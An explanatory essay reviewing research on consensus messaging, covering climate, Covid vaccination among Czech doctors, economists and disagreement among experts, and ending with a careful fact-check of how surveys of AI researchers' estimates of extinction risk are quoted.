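Telling a pollster that people should do more takes no effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a 2024 experiment led by Madalina Vlasceanu with 59,440 people in 63 countries, included a measure of effort. Participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The team compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action, including a consensus message. None led people to plant more trees than the control group did, and several led them to plant fewer, probably because they took up time that participants would otherwise have spent on the task. When the researchers adjusted for the time each one took, five increased planting, including the consensus message. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive.

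Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points out of 100, so the consensus message had a smaller average effect. Its effect seemed to vary between countries, from a gain of 9 per cent in Romania to a loss of 5 per cent in Canada. But the 411 Romanians were split between 12 groups, so only about 35 would have seen the message, and differences like these could easily be noise.

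### Czech doctors and Covid vaccines

The best evidence that a consensus message can change behaviour comes from medicine. In February 2021, early in the Czech Republic's Covid vaccination campaign, the national medical chamber emailed its members a short survey, and 9,650 doctors replied, 24 per cent of those who got the email. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 89 per cent of them trusted the approved vaccines and 90 per cent wanted to be vaccinated or already had been. Despite the low response rate, the survey can't have been far wrong, because about 88 per cent of Czech doctors later got vaccinated.

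The public did not know how many doctors trusted the vaccines. In a sample of 2,101 adults, the most common guess was half, and the average guess was 61 per cent. In March the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of these people three charts of the doctors' answers, and followed both groups until the end of November.

Two weeks later, the people who had seen the charts put doctors' trust in the vaccines 5 points higher than the others did. That is less than a fifth of the gap between the average guess and the truth. In the American replication, the message immediately closed more than half of the gap. The subjects are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people forget or discount much of what they read.

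The effect on vaccination was surprisingly large by comparison. From July, when any adult could easily get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to be vaccinated, or one extra person for every 25 who saw them. The estimate is 3.5 points with the statistical adjustments the researchers had planned in advance, and 4.4 with ones chosen automatically. The difference lasted until the study ended, through one of the country's worst waves of Covid.

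People sometimes tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, so the team arranged a separate survey of the same people about vaccination. Only two people gave conflicting answers, one from each half of the sample. The team also asked for details from people's official vaccination certificates, and those who had seen the charts were just as able to supply them as those who had not.

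This worked much better than the climate message, partly because a doctor who gets vaccinated has made the same choice the reader faces, whereas a climate scientist who blames humans for global warming hasn't shown that the reader should support a carbon tax. Vaccination was also free and took only one or two visits. People who wrongly refused a vaccine risked their own health, so they had a personal reason to get the answer right that Kahan's climate sceptics lack. Those who got vaccinated also stayed vaccinated even if they later forgot the charts.

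Other studies of vaccine messages have had mixed results. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* found that Americans who were told about medical agreement became more supportive of vaccines and less likely to link them to autism, though its sample was fairly small and unrepresentative. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, which used data from December 2021, found that people who perceived more agreement were more supportive of vaccination, but found no evidence that changing this perception changed their support. By then Covid vaccines had been widely available in rich countries for months, and many easily persuaded people had probably already had one. The Czech result is impressive, but it comes from one country at an unusually good time for persuading people.

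### Why economists persuade fewer people

Economists' agreement seems to influence the public less. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the answers of the University of Chicago's panel of economists with those of a representative sample of Americans. The two groups' answers differed by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest on questions where economists agreed most and had done the most research. Telling people what the economists thought made little difference.

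Many people doubted the assumptions behind the economists' answers. Jargon doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, and Sapienza and Zingales had simplified the wording of the panel's questions for the telephone survey. For example, most economists consider a carbon tax a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-efficiency rules for cars. Sumo explains in *Economists versus everyone else* that economists generally assume the tax revenue will ultimately go back to consumers. Members of the public didn't expect to see any of it, and preferred more expensive cars to more expensive petrol.

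That doubt is reasonable, and knowing about taxes doesn't make economists better at predicting what a government will do with the money. A law that sent every household a cheque might address the objection, but a higher percentage of economists in favour of the tax wouldn't.

The political scientists Christopher Johnston and Andrew Ballard reported in 2016 that economists' agreement influenced Americans more on technical questions than on symbolic ones, where people already had political loyalties. Economists' influence also depends on their reputation. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* says that trust in economists is low and that few people understand what they do apart from forecasting. If so, many people judge economists by their recession forecasts, which are among the weakest parts of their work.

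### When experts disagree

Većkalov and colleagues tested a second version of their consensus message, which added that 88 per cent of IPCC authors in a survey considered climate change a crisis. The addition did not increase worry, support for action or the belief that there is a crisis. One explanation is that participants had already guessed the figure almost correctly. Another is that 88 per cent is too low to impress people, because it draws attention to the other 12 per cent.

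Earlier work makes the second explanation plausible. In 2014 Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a small amount of scientific dissent could reduce public support for environmental policy. In an experiment published in 2018, Sedona Chinn and colleagues varied the percentage of scientists said to agree. Higher percentages made the science seem more certain. On issues that weren't politically charged, people who saw the science as more certain were more likely to accept the claim and support a related policy.

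Opponents can also make experts seem to disagree. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites studies in which sceptics' claims, news reports that gave sceptics too much space, and a conspiracy video each lowered perceived consensus. In Logemann, Rode and colleagues' *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025), American participants who read misinformation lowered their estimates of the consensus, which was associated with less support for public action.

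*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, an earlier study by van der Linden and others, tested the 97 per cent figure against an opposing message, the Oregon Petition. People who saw both ended up roughly where they had started. Warning them beforehand about such tactics preserved part of the gain from the figure. A campaign therefore can't count on the effects measured in experiments without an opposing message.

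Reporting real disagreement among experts about a claim is likely to make people slightly less favourable to it. In pooled experiments, the drop was about an eighth of a standard deviation, with no sign that the communicator lost credibility. Communicators therefore seem to lose little by reporting disagreement honestly, which is useful to know in a field as divided as AI.

### What a message about AI risk could say

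In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, surveyed ways to counter misinformation about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans in every important respect. He drew heavily on research about global warming and suggested that the methods could help build consensus among experts. AI researchers have to reach a consensus before anyone can publicize it. Climate campaigners could start with a finding that nearly all specialists accepted, whereas AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, with some estimates much higher and many at zero.

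It is also unclear whether a message about AI would correct a mistaken belief. In the Czech trial, the effect came from people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines. Before telling the public what AI researchers think about extinction, a campaigner would need to know what the public assumes those researchers think. Someone who assumes that most of them expect a catastrophe would become less worried on hearing the real figures.

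Support for a general statement of concern may already be too high to rise much. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. As with climate change, people agree that a problem deserves attention much more readily than they accept the cost of a particular policy.

The Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how an audience responded to arguments about AI risk. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on why he thinks superhuman AI would threaten human survival. He then discussed it with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the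 survey both before and after the event.

The median answer for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, but the average, calculated from the middle of each band, rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard "a little" about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Severin Field's warnings about advanced technology had also barely changed the views of the AI researchers who read them. Ten experts are far too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade, but people who already know the arguments plausibly have less to learn from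 hearing them again.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of answering the same question twice or sitting in a room full of worried people. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answered again straight after the talk, and some may have felt they ought to look persuaded, though the poll was anonymous. They also had to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, an assumption the researchers' survey didn't include.

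The audience in this study heard one side's case and some objections, not a report of what experts believe, so even a perfect version of the study wouldn't have tested consensus messaging. A proper test would show the results of a survey of researchers to a randomly chosen half of a representative sample, then measure everyone's beliefs and support for specific policies, preferably some weeks later.

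### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known message about expert opinion on AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign against harmful technology, made it famous in their 2023 presentation *The AI Dilemma*. Their version gave the cause of extinction as people's inability to control AI, but others who repeat the message often leave out the cause.

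The claim goes back to the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which had 738 respondents. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) describes three questions someone could have in mind.

| What might happen | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 48% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | Half at most |
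| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | Half at least |

The last two entries follow from the definition of a median. If the median, or middle answer, is 10 per cent, at least half of the respondents gave 10 per cent or more. If the median is 5 per cent, at most half gave 10 per cent or more.

Only the question about control matches what Harris and Raskin told their audience. The survey gave different people different questions, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in 2023 that 162 people had answered the one about control. So "half of AI researchers" was about 81 people. Even if the 162 had been a random sample of the field, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points.

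The 48 per cent figure comes from the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which is vaguer than the two questions about extinction. Extinction was only an example in that question, so a respondent could have been thinking of a lasting dictatorship. Grace added the extinction questions because the older wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect. A quarter of those who answered the older question put the chance at zero, but people who cite the 48 per cent figure rarely mention this.

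The claim held up in 2023, when four times as many people answered the question about control and the median was again 10 per cent.

| Sentence | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| "Half of AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity." | No. A 10 per cent chance means that extinction probably won't happen. |
| "AI researchers agree that there is a 5 per cent risk of extinction." | No. This is the median of widely spread answers. |
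| "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction." | Not as it stands. It is roughly true of respondents to one version of the question, which also covered permanent disempowerment. |
| "In a 2022 survey, 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and 25 per cent gave no chance." | Yes. |
| "In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment." | Yes. |

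A journalist with room for only one of these sentences should use the last, because it has the largest sample and includes the effect of the wording. It is clumsy and would probably persuade fewer people than "97 per cent of climate scientists agree". If it has to be shorter, "about four in ten respondents" is safer than "half", because only the question about losing control got a figure above 50 per cent.
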